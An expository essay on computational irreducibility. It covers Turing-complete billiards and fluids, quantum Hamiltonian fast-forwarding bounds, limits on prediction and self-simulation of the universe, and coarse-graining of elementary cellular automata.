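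Miranda and Ramos (2025) show in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that one particle bouncing inside a flat table with fixed walls is enough to simulate any Turing machine. Moore had suspected that such a simple system could not compute. For each Turing machine, Miranda and Ramos design a table in which curved walls shift the digits that encode the tape and wavy walls rewrite them. No program can decide for all such tables and starting points whether the particle's path will repeat. Near-collisions in the three-body problem resemble billiards, so they suggest that undecidability might occur there too, but this is only an analogy, and nobody has built a computer from three gravitating bodies.

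The table needs infinitely many, ever finer ripples in its walls, so it couldn't be made of atoms. Storing a tape in a position is also limited by precision. With base-3 digits, a coordinate one metre long and accurate to the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, can hold only about 21 symbols. Even accuracy to the Planck length would allow only about 73. A machine with so short a tape has finitely many states, so whether it halts is decidable. These constructions prove that the idealised equations can have undecidable consequences, but not that any physical object does.

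### Fluids that compute

Cardona and colleagues showed that a fluid obeying the Euler equations, which describe flow without viscosity, can act as a computer. They converted a reversible universal Turing machine into an area-preserving map of a disc, then constructed a flow in which a fluid particle crosses the disc repeatedly. Each time it returns, the particle's position on the disc has changed according to one step of the machine. The flow is steady, so the computation takes place in the particle's path. The particle reaches a chosen region if and only if the machine halts with a chosen stretch of output. The fluid fills a three-dimensional sphere whose geometry they designed for the purpose.

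Many particle paths in the same fluid are easy to predict. Outside a doughnut-shaped region around the computer, every particle moves in a circle, and a single division gives its position at any later time. Inside that region, the fluid is like Rule 110. If the universal machine is reasonably efficient, no method can predict all the particles exponentially faster than the fluid moves, but a particle that encodes a trivial program may still be easy to predict. Undecidability affects only questions with no time limit.

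Viscosity stops this computer. With viscosity ν, the speed of the flow after time t is e^(−νt) times its initial value, so a particle never travels farther than the original flow would have carried it in a time of 1/ν. For ν = 0.01, that is 100 units of time. A faster initial flow completes more steps, but still only a finite number. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) therefore left open whether a viscous fluid that starts with finite energy could be a universal computer.

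Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, found steady flows for which the viscous term is exactly zero, so they never slow down, whatever the viscosity. These flows need a space with a suitable kind of hole, such as a three-dimensional version of the surface of a doughnut, so they can't exist on the sphere. The geometry must also usually be deformed by a large amount before the flow can act as a computer. The result shows that viscosity doesn't rule out computation in principle, but it is not evidence that water in a pipe can compute.

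There is also some dispute about what counts as computing. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) accepts that fluids like these are Turing-complete in one sense but argues that they do not emulate Turing machines under a stricter formal definition. The particle paths are undecidable whichever definition is better.

### How often a simple system is universal

Engineered examples can't show how common universality is. In *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) determine how common it is among the maps that replace x with ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 4. They start from x = ½ and apply the map repeatedly, recording 0 whenever x is below ½ and 1 otherwise. They encode each yes-or-no question about a whole number as a short string of 0s and 1s, using the same fast method for every a. The answer is "yes" if the string ever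 appears in the record.

For at least one value of a, these questions are as hard as the halting problem. But for almost every a, a program that can look up the digits of a answers them all in polynomial time. The exceptions have total length zero, so a value chosen at random has probability zero of being one of them. Rojas and Yampolsky also prove that every universal case is chaotic. The converse is false, because the chaotic values of a have positive total length and the polynomial-time result covers almost all of them.

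This counts against Wolfram's view that almost all systems with complicated behaviour are universal. But the theorem allows exceptions with total length zero, and the numbers that a program can compute also have total length zero. It therefore leaves open what happens at a = 3.9 or any other value that someone could specify, which are the cases Wolfram's claim is about. The theorem also covers only whether a string ever appears, not the state at step n. In the chaotic cases, the paper's method for reading the first N symbols takes time polynomial in N, and the paper doesn't show that anyone could find the Nth symbol without the others.

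### The parity argument for quantum systems

Researchers have proved limits on the computation needed to find a quantum system's state at a given time. A matrix called the Hamiltonian determines the system's possible energies and how its state changes. Fast-forwarding a Hamiltonian means computing the state after time t with resources that grow more slowly than t. A quantum computer is the natural machine for this. It stores the state in qubits (two-valued quantum systems) and changes it with gates that act on one or two qubits at a time.

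Berry, Ahokas and colleagues, in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians*, proved that no method can fast-forward every Hamiltonian, even among those with at most two nonzero entries in each row. Their proof turns a counting problem into a physical system:

1. Take N hidden bits. Finding their parity, which means whether the number of 1s is odd or even, takes a quantum computer at least N/2 look-ups.
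2. Imagine a particle on two parallel rails, each with N + 1 stations. Between stations j − 1 and j, the rails cross if bit j is 1 and run straight if it is 0.
3. Choose the strengths of the links between stations so that a particle that starts at one end of the upper rail is certain to be at the far end at a known time.
4. At that time the particle is on the lower rail if the number of 1s is odd, and on the upper rail if it is even. With bits 1, 0, 1, 1 it crosses three times and finishes on the lower rail.

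A simulation of this particle therefore finds the parity. Answering a request for a row of H takes at most two of the hidden bits, so the simulation must make at least N/4 requests. Berry and colleagues multiply time by the size of the largest energy, because doubling every energy makes a system run twice as fast. In these units the journey takes πN/2, so the number of requests must grow at least in proportion to time. With 1,000 bits, the time is about 1,571 and the simulation needs at least 250 requests. They also gave a method in which the number of requests grows only slightly faster than time, so little improvement is possible in the general case.

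The theorem assumes that the computer can learn about H only by querying its entries. This assumption makes the lower bound provable, but the difficulty comes from reading N unknown bits, not from the motion itself. Someone who already knows the bits can count the 1s and place the particle on the correct rail at once. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that individual Hamiltonians may have structure that makes them much easier to simulate.

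Exact simulation is harder still. *Exponential improvement in precision for simulating sparse Hamiltonians* (2013) points out that at any time after the start, the particle has a tiny chance of being found at the far end, and if it is there, it is on the correct rail. An exact simulation of even a brief moment would therefore allow a slightly better than chance guess at the parity, and even that slight advantage takes a number of look-ups proportional to N. Allowing a small error removes this requirement for short times.

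Zlokapa, Allen and Harrow (2026), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Hamiltonian Simulation*, obtained a limit without hiding a parity problem in the system. If the Hamiltonian H is a sum of L equally strong terms, simulating it for time t with error ε takes at least on the order of Lt or t²/ε gates, whichever is smaller. As ε approaches zero, t²/ε grows without limit, so a nearly exact simulation has to deal with every term. Their hard cases are simple at each moment, but the Hamiltonian keeps changing and the simulation has to follow each change. If the Hamiltonian in these cases stayed fixed, a quantum computer could skip the intermediate steps. The bound is therefore weak evidence about a universe whose laws never change.

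### Skipping ahead by measuring energy

A state with a definite energy E changes only in its phase, an angle that turns at a rate proportional to E. Atia and Aharonov (2016) used this in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* to prove that a quantum computer can fast-forward a system to exponentially late times if and only if it can efficiently measure the system's energy to exponential precision.

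Distinguishing two nearby energies of a quantum system normally takes a long time because their phases drift apart slowly, but a computer that can jump to a late time can avoid the wait. Conversely, a computer that can measure the energy precisely without disturbing the state can jump to a late time t by multiplying the energy by t to get the phase, applying that phase and undoing the measurement. Similarly, in Kepler's problem, knowing the period precisely allows a calculation to ignore the completed orbits.

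Atia and Aharonov took an example from Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring a number N. Each step multiplies a number by a fixed y and keeps the remainder on division by N. Repeated squaring replaces 2ⁿ such steps with about n squarings, so the system can be fast-forwarded even though nobody knows its energies in advance. The energies depend on how many steps it takes to return to the starting number, which Shor's algorithm finds in order to factor N. A large enough quantum computer could use that algorithm to factor the number in a time-lock puzzle and skip the puzzle's trillions of squarings.

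Several families of physical systems also have shortcuts:

- If all the terms of H commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter, a computer can apply the total effect of each term separately. A row of spins turning independently in a magnetic field is the simplest case.
- For electrons that don't interact with one another, the computer has to analyse only an n × n matrix for n sites, instead of one with 2ⁿ rows. This includes electrons that disorder traps in place.
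- If exchanging any two spins leaves H unchanged, Gu, Somma and Şahinoğlu (2021), in *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution*, show how to split it into small blocks. For 300 spins there are 2³⁰⁰ basic states, but no block needs more than 301 rows.

Gu and colleagues found smaller speedups for certain spin systems at low energies. They also point out that any fixed system of n qubits has a shortcut for late enough times, because a computer can calculate all the system's energies once, in a number of steps exponential in n, and reuse them for every time t. Definitions of fast-forwarding therefore depend on how the amount of computation grows with system size, much as definitions of irreducibility require one program to work for every n.

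No general method is likely to find exponential shortcuts. Atia and Aharonov proved that if a quantum computer could efficiently simulate a system at exponentially late times for every easily described Hamiltonian of the kind Berry and colleagues used, it could also solve in polynomial time every problem that needs only a modest amount of memory. Hardly anyone expects this to be possible, because some of those problems seem to need exponentially many steps.

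*An Oracle-Free Quantum Algorithm for Nonadiabatic Quantum Molecular Dynamics* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from these theorems, calling the motion of certain excited molecules "computationally irreducible". The argument doesn't support this, because the theorems are about the hardest Hamiltonians in a class, and a particular molecule may not be among them. The paper also points out that the terms of the molecule's Hamiltonian don't commute, but the same is true of many systems of non-interacting electrons, which still have shortcuts.

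Contact with an environment can also change how long a simulation takes. *Efficient simulation of sparse Markovian quantum dynamics* (2016) extended the parity argument to systems that lose information to their surroundings. But *Fast-forwardable Lindbladians imply quantum phase estimation* (2025) describes one such system that a quantum computer can simulate in roughly the square root of the usual time. The system evolves as if by many short steps, each forwards or backwards at random. Most of the steps cancel, so after N steps it is usually only about √N steps from where it started.

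### Parallel quantum computers

The parity argument doesn't limit parallel computers, because a machine with enough processors can look up all N bits at once. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (Chia, Chung and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a task in which the computer has to follow a long chain of addresses, where each look-up gives the location of the next. The paper measures running time by the number of layers of gates, where all the gates in a layer act at the same time.

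If the addresses come from a random table that the computer can only query, the number of layers must grow in proportion to t. This result needs no unproved assumption. Without such a table, Chia and colleagues assume that some easily computed function has no parallel shortcut when a computer applies it to its own output again and again. Repeated squaring won't do, because quantum computers have a shortcut for it, so they use the scrambling functions of cryptography. The minimum number of layers is then about t/s, where s is the number of gates in one application. For n qubits with t = n¹⁰ and s = n², that is n⁸ layers, or t^0.8. (They print the corresponding general formula as a power of t when it should be a power of n.)

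The conclusion also covers simulators that aren't ordinary computers, such as a physical system that imitates another and whose parts all evolve at the same time. Under the same assumption, Chia and colleagues show that no simulator made of parts that interact only with their neighbours can run much faster than the hardest systems in the class they study.

### Typical quantum systems

These limits all apply to specially constructed systems, but Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2026), in *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics*, proved one for almost all systems of qubits on a lattice in which only nearby qubits interact. For these systems, no circuit whose size is polynomial in the number of qubits can produce the state at every time. Systems that have such circuits, including those whose Hamiltonian terms commute, form a set of measure zero, so an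 arbitrarily small random change to the interactions will almost certainly remove the shortcut.

The proof counts circuits instead of hiding a problem in H:

1. Circuits with at most G gates can produce only about G^G clearly different states, up to a constant in the exponent.
2. In almost all systems, no two different collections of the same number of energy levels have exactly the same total, so the phases never fall into a simple repeating pattern.
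3. A typical simple starting state is a mixture of exponentially many energies. Together with the previous point, this means that the evolving state spends only a doubly exponentially small fraction of its time near any given state.
4. Even when G is exponential in n, with a small enough exponent, the total time spent near all the states in step 1 is a tiny fraction of the whole. At almost every time, the state therefore needs exponentially many gates.

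Unlike the parity argument, this rules out polynomial-size circuits even for someone who knows H completely and has unlimited time to design a circuit for each t. No comparable result exists for Rule 30. Counting circuits wouldn't help there, because each row number corresponds to only one row, which a short program already produces.

The theorem still allows large savings. Lee and colleagues prove that the number of gates becomes exponential at very late times, but they don't prove Adam Brown and Leonard Susskind's conjecture that it grows in proportion to time. A method that took √t gates instead of t would therefore be consistent with the theorem. The theorem also applies only to preparing the whole state, and small regions remain much easier to prepare when the system settles into thermal equilibrium.

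The theorem also does not cover systems with the same law everywhere. Lee and colleagues let the strength of every interaction vary separately from place to place. Systems whose interaction strengths match throughout the lattice form a set of measure zero, and a theorem about almost all systems need not hold for such a set. As far as physicists can tell, the laws of the universe are the same everywhere.

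## A computer inside the universe that simulates the universe

The simulators considered so far were separate from the systems they simulated. A computer inside the universe has to get its memory and energy from the universe, and a complete simulation of the universe has to include the computer itself.

### Fitting the whole into a part

Suppose a universe consists of a trillion black or white cells, and a billion of them serve as a computer's memory. The universe has 2 to the power 10¹² possible states, and the memory has only 2 to the power 10⁹. Any code for storing the universe's state in the memory must therefore use the same memory state for many different states of the universe, so the memory cannot record exactly which one the universe is in.

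This rules out a computer that could represent every state the universe might be in. But a computer simulating the universe needs to represent only the states that actually occur, and those may have a short description. For example, the rule, the computer's own program and the number of steps determine any later state if every cell outside the computer starts white.

The computer still can't store a state of a trillion cells, but with Williams's method it could work out one cell at a time. A pattern growing from a simple start would fill a three-dimensional cube of that many cells in about 5,000 steps. Finding the colour of any chosen cell in that cube would need roughly a hundred million bits of memory, up to a constant factor.

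Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) argue in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* that a computer inside the universe couldn't have enough memory to simulate it. They estimate that the universe contains 10⁷⁸ to 10⁸² particles, and reason that a computer obeying the same physics would need at least one particle to represent each of them, so it would have to be as large as the universe. Their argument holds if the computer must store an arbitrary state all at once, but not if a short program can generate the universe's actual state, and nobody knows whether one can.

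### How much the universe could compute

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the visible universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits. The limit on operations comes from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most 2E/πħ fully distinguishable states per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd counts each change of state as an operation.

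If the universe has density ρ and age t, light can have crossed a region with a volume of roughly c³t³, which contains energy of about ρc²·c³t³. Multiplying by the time and dividing by ħ gives

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

For a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years, this is about 10¹²⁰. Lloyd also writes the number as the square of the universe's age in Planck times. An age of 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times gives 6 × 10¹²¹, so the estimate is rough. Lloyd deliberately ignored factors such as 2π.

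The number of bits the universe can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of quantum states available to it. This number would be greatest if all matter turned into radiation. Lloyd found that it would then be about 10⁹⁰, which is roughly the number of operations to the power ¾. Gravity might store much more. Many physicists think the information in a region is limited by its surface area, measured in squares one Planck length wide, which would raise the total to about 10¹²⁰ bits. Confirming that figure would require a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has.

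Lloyd's figures limit what any computer inside the visible universe could have done so far, even one made of all its matter. Lloyd also treats them as the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. That holds for a direct simulation, but not for every method. For example, a quantum computer can fast-forward spins turning independently in a magnetic field, even though the energy limit allows the spins more and more operations as time passes. Showing that 10¹²⁰ operations is the minimum for all methods would require a proof that the universe has no such shortcut.

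Without a computational shortcut, a computer inside the universe would take far longer to simulate the universe's history than that history took. A computer that used the Earth's entire mass as energy, at the Margolus–Levitin limit, would perform about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second. It would need about 10³⁷ years to simulate the 14 billion years so far.

### Doing the opposite of a prediction

A computer could not announce correct predictions of everything around it, even with unlimited memory and speed. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A computer that has to feed its prediction to the box will always be wrong about which light will flash, even though the box is completely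 deterministic and anyone could build one.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to an equation. Let P be the prediction, 0 or 1, and A what the box does. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the box makes A = not-P, so P would have to equal not-P, which is impossible. More data or more speed won't help. In general, an announced prediction can be correct only if the device's response has a fixed point, a prediction that brings about the predicted result. This box has none because it reverses the prediction, but a box that copied the prediction would have two.

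The computer can still work out what the box will do. If it prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution, for example, it can know in advance that the box will do 1. It could write the correct answer on paper and seal it in an envelope, but it can't give that answer to the box. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish external predictability, which determinism guarantees for an ideal observer outside the universe, from embedded predictability, which would require some part of the universe to predict everything else in it.

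A prediction can fail even if it is kept secret. In a version that the philosopher Michael Scriven published in 1965, the box calculates the prediction itself from the same data as the computer, then does the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the prediction can still be right if the computer finishes first and the box has no time to catch up. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this complication by requiring the computer to reveal its prediction at a fixed time that leaves the box long enough to respond.

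None of this contradicts determinism. Ismael points out that the total state of the world determines the future, and no part of the world can collect that state. Observers could gather facts forever without learning that they had them all. In relativity, for example, what happens here in a year can depend on anything that is now within one light year, but light from the edge of that region takes the whole year to arrive. An observer who relies on incoming signals therefore gets the last of the data only as the event happens. A program that started from the correct laws and a simple initial state wouldn't need those signals, but nothing inside the universe could confirm that it had the right initial state.

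### The slowdown theorem

Gorard (2018), in *The Slowdown Theorem*, used the same reversal to argue that physical systems, and the universe if it is computable, can't have shortcuts. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a closed, deterministic system that contains a Turing machine T, perhaps connected to some experiment. The system starts in state A and ends in state B.
2. Suppose that every such system has a shortcut. For each one there is then a Turing machine, T\*\*, that calculates B from any A in fewer steps than the system takes.
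3. T is part of the system, so its output can be read off from B.
4. Build T so that it runs T\*\* on A. If T\*\* predicts that T will output X, T outputs Y instead. Otherwise T outputs X.
5. The system then ends in a state that T\*\* did not predict. So this T\*\* can't exist, and at least one system is irreducible.

The mistake is in the order of construction. In line 2, T\*\* is a shortcut for a system that already contains T, so T has to be built first, but in line 4 T contains T\*\*, so T\*\* would have to be built before T. The assumption provides a shortcut for each finished system, but not a way to build that shortcut into the system.

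T could avoid this if some fixed procedure turned the description of any machine into a faster version, because T could apply the procedure to its own description. The linear speed-up theorem provides such a procedure, at least for long computations. But there is still no contradiction if T runs a faster version of itself and reverses the answer. The faster version does whatever T does, including waiting for a still faster version to answer, so neither ever stops. The argument therefore can't exclude speed-ups by a constant factor, although Gorard counts saving even a single step as a shortcut.

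Limiting how long T waits fixes the argument and essentially turns it into the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. Wolfram had already noted in his 2002 book that diagonal arguments produce functions whose computation exceeds any given bound.

For any one program that is supposed to forecast every machine early enough for the machine to respond, someone can build a machine that runs the program on the machine's own description and does the opposite of the forecast. The program fails on that machine, but another program may predict it perfectly well. So even though every such predictor fails on some system, no single system has to defeat every predictor. The time hierarchy theorem reaches the stronger conclusion by giving one machine infinitely many inputs and using different inputs to defeat different rival programs, but a universe that runs once from a single initial state has only one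 input.

Gorard then concludes that no simulation of a computable universe can be faster than the universe itself, unless the universe's laws prevent anyone from building a universal computer. This would be nearly right if an irreducible machine actually ran somewhere in the universe, because a fast simulation of the universe would also predict the machine's behavior. But the theorem shows at most that such a machine is possible. A universe whose laws permit universal computers may never contain one, just as an all-white row under Rule 110 never does. Even a universe that did contain one could be simulated much faster than it runs if it consisted only of the slowed-down universal computer.

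Gorard's worked example has a similar gap. A Turing machine's output sets the height of a cannon, which fires a particle at a wedge, and the particle bounces up into one detector or down into another. The flight can be arbitrarily slow. Gorard infers that a simulation might have to follow the whole flight, and that the result can be undecidable. But once the cannon is in position, comparing its height with that of the wedge gives the answer, however long the flight takes. And if the particle always lands eventually, the result is decidable by waiting for it to land.

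The argument doesn't limit a predictor if the system never receives the prediction and can't reproduce it in time. Astronomers can forecast eclipses because the Moon doesn't respond to the forecast. Gorard's claim that the hypothesis of a computable universe has no predictive power doesn't follow, because physicists can test a computable law on small, predictable systems without simulating the universe faster than it runs.

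Line 4 poses another difficulty because T receives A, the complete starting state of a system that includes T. A machine that simulates itself and its surroundings must contain a full description of itself, which sounds impossible.

### How a program can contain itself

A program that prints its own text shows how it can be done. The obvious attempt is an instruction to print a quoted copy of the program. But the quotation would have to contain the instruction and the quotation marks, then another quotation inside those, and so on without end. The solution is to use one piece of text in two ways:

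Print this twice, with the second copy in quotation marks: "Print this twice, with the second copy in quotation marks:"

Here "this" refers to the quoted text. Anyone who follows the instruction writes that text once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole line. The text serves first as an instruction and then as data, so it doesn't need to contain another copy of itself.

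Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use its own text in any computation, not just print it. Let Q(x, y) be any computable function of an input x and a program text y. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program e whose output on every x is Q(x, e), wherever Q is defined. The proof generalises the self-printing line:

1. For any program t that takes two inputs, let S(t) be the program that, given x, runs t on the pair (t, x). Producing S(t) from t only requires attaching a copy of t as data.
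2. Let k be a program that, given (t, x), works out the text of S(t) and then calculates Q(x, S(t)).
3. Let e be S(k). Given x, it runs k on (k, x), which calculates Q(x, S(k)). This is Q(x, e).

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states the theorem in terms of fixed points. For any computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. If the transformation turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, the fixed point is a program that prints its own text.

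The theorem does not let a program do the opposite of what it does. If Q(x, e) means "run e on x and reverse the answer", the theorem still provides a program e, but e never stops. Q is then undefined, so the theorem does not guarantee an output. A self-simulation has to avoid running forever in this way.

### A universe that simulates itself

Some cellular automata can simulate themselves without any part of the grid containing a simulation of the whole. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) calls an automaton globally universal if it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension through a uniform local code. In the Game of Life, for example, a block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells can simulate a single cell, taking 35,328 steps per simulated step. An infinite grid of these blocks simulates the Game of Life, but the simulation fills the entire grid.

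Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a computer occupying only part of a universe can simulate all of it, including itself. The proof assumes a universe with these properties:

- Time passes in steps, and each state determines the next.
- The universe consists of a computer and an environment. The environment has finitely many possible states, but the computer's memory can grow without limit.
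- The physical Church–Turing thesis holds, so a program can calculate the state of this universe at any step from its starting state.
- The computer can run any program. It starts with only the program in its memory and reads its data from the environment.

Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions, and allows "universe" to mean a simplified description of part of one. The proof is then short:

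1. Choose a step number d. By the third assumption, a program can calculate the state of the whole universe at step d from the environment's starting state w and the computer's starting program n.
2. Let Q(w, n) be that state. By Kleene's theorem, some program e produces Q(w, e) for every w.
3. Load e into the computer and let it read w. It eventually stops, and its output is the state of the universe at step d, including the state of the computer while it was running e.

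Q is always defined here because the universe has some state at step d whether or not the computer has finished by then. The program that only reverses its own answer is therefore not a counterexample.

Wolpert's paper also describes a simple program of this kind. The computer copies down the environment's starting state and then does nothing but count until step d. Its own state is then easy to describe, since it consists of the copy and a counter showing d. The computer then calculates the environment's state at step d and writes the two descriptions together. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. The definition also permits a worse form, in which the computer waits until step d and copies the environment's state then. Cutting the computer off from the environment after an early step prevents only the worse form.

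Wolpert proposes a set of masses moving under Newtonian gravity as an example of a real system with these properties. He labels each possible starting position on a grid with a starting state of some universal computer, and labels later positions with the states that the computer would have reached. But reading the answer from the masses requires knowing the labels, and working them out means running the computer, so the example doesn't show that the masses compute anything.

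### Why the copies don't go on forever

A computer that simulates the universe containing it needs room for only finitely many nested simulations at any step, provided the simulation runs slower than the universe. Neukart and colleagues argue that self-simulation needs infinite resources, because the simulated computer would have to simulate the universe too, and so would the computer in that simulation. But suppose the computer needs ten steps to simulate each step of the universe. When the universe reaches step 1,000,000, the simulation has reached step 100,000, the simulation inside it has reached step 10,000, and the next levels have reached steps 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. No deeper level has started, so the computer needs room for six copies of the environment. Each tenfold increase in the length of the run adds one more copy.

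Wolpert also describes an infinite regress of copies of a person inside nested simulations. But in any finite run with a delay like this, the regress stops after finitely many levels.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert's framework shows that deeper levels of simulation don't have to be computationally weaker. This is true of what they could compute with unlimited time and memory, but in the example each level runs at a tenth of the speed of the one above it.

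### Whether a self-simulation must arrive late

Wolpert proved that the computer always finishes after the moment it simulates, provided the environment has more than one possible state. Suppose it finished by step d. The definition requires the finished output to stay in memory, so at step d the memory would contain a description of the environment and of the memory itself. The memory's contents would then have to be longer than themselves, which is impossible. (Wolpert assumes only that adding the environment to the description never makes it shorter. The proof needs it to become longer, as it does in any ordinary code that writes out both parts.)

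The paper contains little else about running time. It leaves open how small the ratio of finishing time to d can be, and how hard it is to find the program for a given d. The counting program gives some idea of how long a run can take. If the environment has 1,000 cells, each update takes one step and d is 1,000,000, the computer waits a million steps and then performs a billion updates. It finishes near step 1,001,000,000, which is about 1,000 times d. A program for a later moment might finish sooner than one for an earlier moment.

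The delay depends on the requirement that the output stay in memory. Consider a universe that contains only a computer and a light that alternates between on and off at every step. The computer notes whether the light is on at the start. It writes down that at step 1,000,000 the light will be in its starting state and the computer will have stopped with a blank memory. By step 1,000, it has cleared its memory and stopped. The forecast correctly describes the whole universe, including the computer, almost a million steps in advance.

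This example also refutes a claim by Neukart and colleagues that a computer that finishes its forecast early "will always predict its own incorrect internal state". Making a forecast changes the computer, but the computer can include that change in the forecast. The forecast succeeds here because a shortcut exists for computing the environment's behavior and nothing acts against the forecast. If the light were wired to read the forecast and do the opposite, no early forecast available to the light could be correct. A simulation that finished late would still work, because the light would already have acted.

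The valid part of the diagonal argument is therefore compatible with Wolpert's proof, and so are two of Wolpert's earlier impossibility results. *An Incompleteness Theorem for Calculating the Future* proves that even an infinitely fast computer cannot, for every physical system, take the system's state and correctly predict its future state before it occurs. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* proves that no physical computer can accept every computational task about the universe. Both theorems concern computers that must handle every system or every task, whereas the self-simulating program deals with one universe and one chosen moment, and can give its answer after that moment.

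Memory is a bigger obstacle in our universe than the diagonal argument. Wolpert's computer has to work for every starting state of its environment and end with a complete written description, so it needs at least as many bits as the environment. If the visible universe can hold 10⁹⁰ bits, the computer would take up at least half of them. It is easier to imagine a computer simulating itself and a small sealed room, but the computer may be unable to read in the room's starting state if every quantum detail counts. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Wolpert leaves open whether this rules out self-simulation at the quantum level.

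## Simulations that leave details out

Wolpert's self-simulating computer needs so much memory because it has to record every detail. Most scientific predictions omit nearly all of the detail. Irreducibility concerns a system's complete state, so it doesn't rule out a quick way to approximate that state.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this on the elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and, at greater length, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They used a method called coarse-graining, in which they replaced groups of cells with single summary values and looked for a rule that governs the summaries.

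### Grouping cells

Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N neighbouring cells, called supercells.
2. Choose a projection P, which assigns a summary colour to every possible block. Some different blocks must share a colour, so the summary loses information.
3. Take any three neighbouring blocks x, y and z, and run the original rule for N steps. These 3N cells determine the new contents of the middle block, written Aᴺ(x, y, z).
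4. Look for a coarse rule B that gives the new block's colour from the three old colours alone.

The coarse rule must satisfy

P(Aᴺ(x, y, z)) = B(P(x), P(y), P(z)) for all blocks x, y and z.

In other words, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If this holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of them.

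The condition fails if two rows have the same summary but later have different ones. Suppose we coarse-grain Rule 30 with blocks of two cells, colouring a block black if both its cells are black and white otherwise. The rows 000000 and 000010 both become white, white, white. After two steps, the middle block is 00 in the first case and 11 in the second, so no coarse rule can give the correct result for both.

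Rule 146 can be coarse-grained with blocks of three. It turns a cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black, and from a random start its pattern looks disordered. A coarse cell is black only if all three of its cells are black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. If the first window of three were 100, the second would have to be 001, and the third would then start with 01, which always gives white. If the first were 001, the second would already start with 01. By the same argument, five black cells can come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

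A block is therefore all black exactly when it and both its neighbours were all black three steps earlier. This is Rule 128 with blocks in place of cells, since Rule 128 gives black only for 111. Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps exactly when the 2t + 1 cells centred on it were black at the start. To find out whether a block is all black at step 3,000 of Rule 146, one only has to check whether 6,003 cells of the starting row are all black. Direct simulation would take about nine million look-ups.

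### How many rules have a coarse version

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the rules obtained from them by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They tried every projection of blocks of up to four cells onto two colours (65,534 projections for four-cell blocks). They also ran a search that merged as few blocks as possible, which usually gave coarse rules with many colours.

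As blocks get larger, it soon becomes impossible to try every projection. For blocks of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections onto two colours. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached this size on a laptop by building each projection piece by piece and abandoning it as soon as it broke the condition. They found 56 new pairs in which one elementary rule is a coarse version of another, all using blocks of five or six cells. They left open how to prove that such a list is complete.

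Rule 110 is the most striking of the 240 because it is universal. The block 01010 can appear only in a starting row, because Rule 110 never produces it. If a coarse cell is black for 01010 and white for every other block of five, all the coarse cells are white after one step and stay white. The coarse version of Rule 110 is therefore Rule 0, which turns every cell white.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found coarse versions of Rule 110 that keep nearly all of its detail. With blocks of six cells, they could merge two of the 64 possible blocks because the difference between them had no effect on later blocks. Dropping such details, which they call irrelevant, leaves a coarse rule as complex as the original. With blocks of N cells, one coarse update replaces N steps of the original, but this constant-factor saving doesn't count as a shortcut. A coarse rule can be simpler than the original only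 if, like the coarse version of Rule 146, it drops relevant details, meaning those that affect what happens later.

### When the summary is empty

A coarse description may be predictable only because it omits everything of interest. From one black cell, Rule 146 produces the same nested triangles as Rule 90, but three neighbouring cells are never all black, so the coarse picture is blank from the start. From a random start, a coarse cell is black at step 30 only if 63 particular cells all started black, a probability of about one in 9 × 10¹⁸. The coarse rule is correct in both cases but gives almost no information about the pattern.

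Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged that the coarse version of Rule 110 could be called trivial, and looked for a better example. They chose a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, whose rule table leaves some entries free. They filled these entries so that a cell keeps its colour, and found a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes. It shows three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the activity around them. This is more informative than a blank row, but it still omits the computation.

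A universal automaton can have an informative coarse version if someone designs it that way. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's example, each cell contains a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves Rule 128, which is easy to predict. The example shows that such a coarse version is possible, but only by putting two systems that never interact into the same cells.

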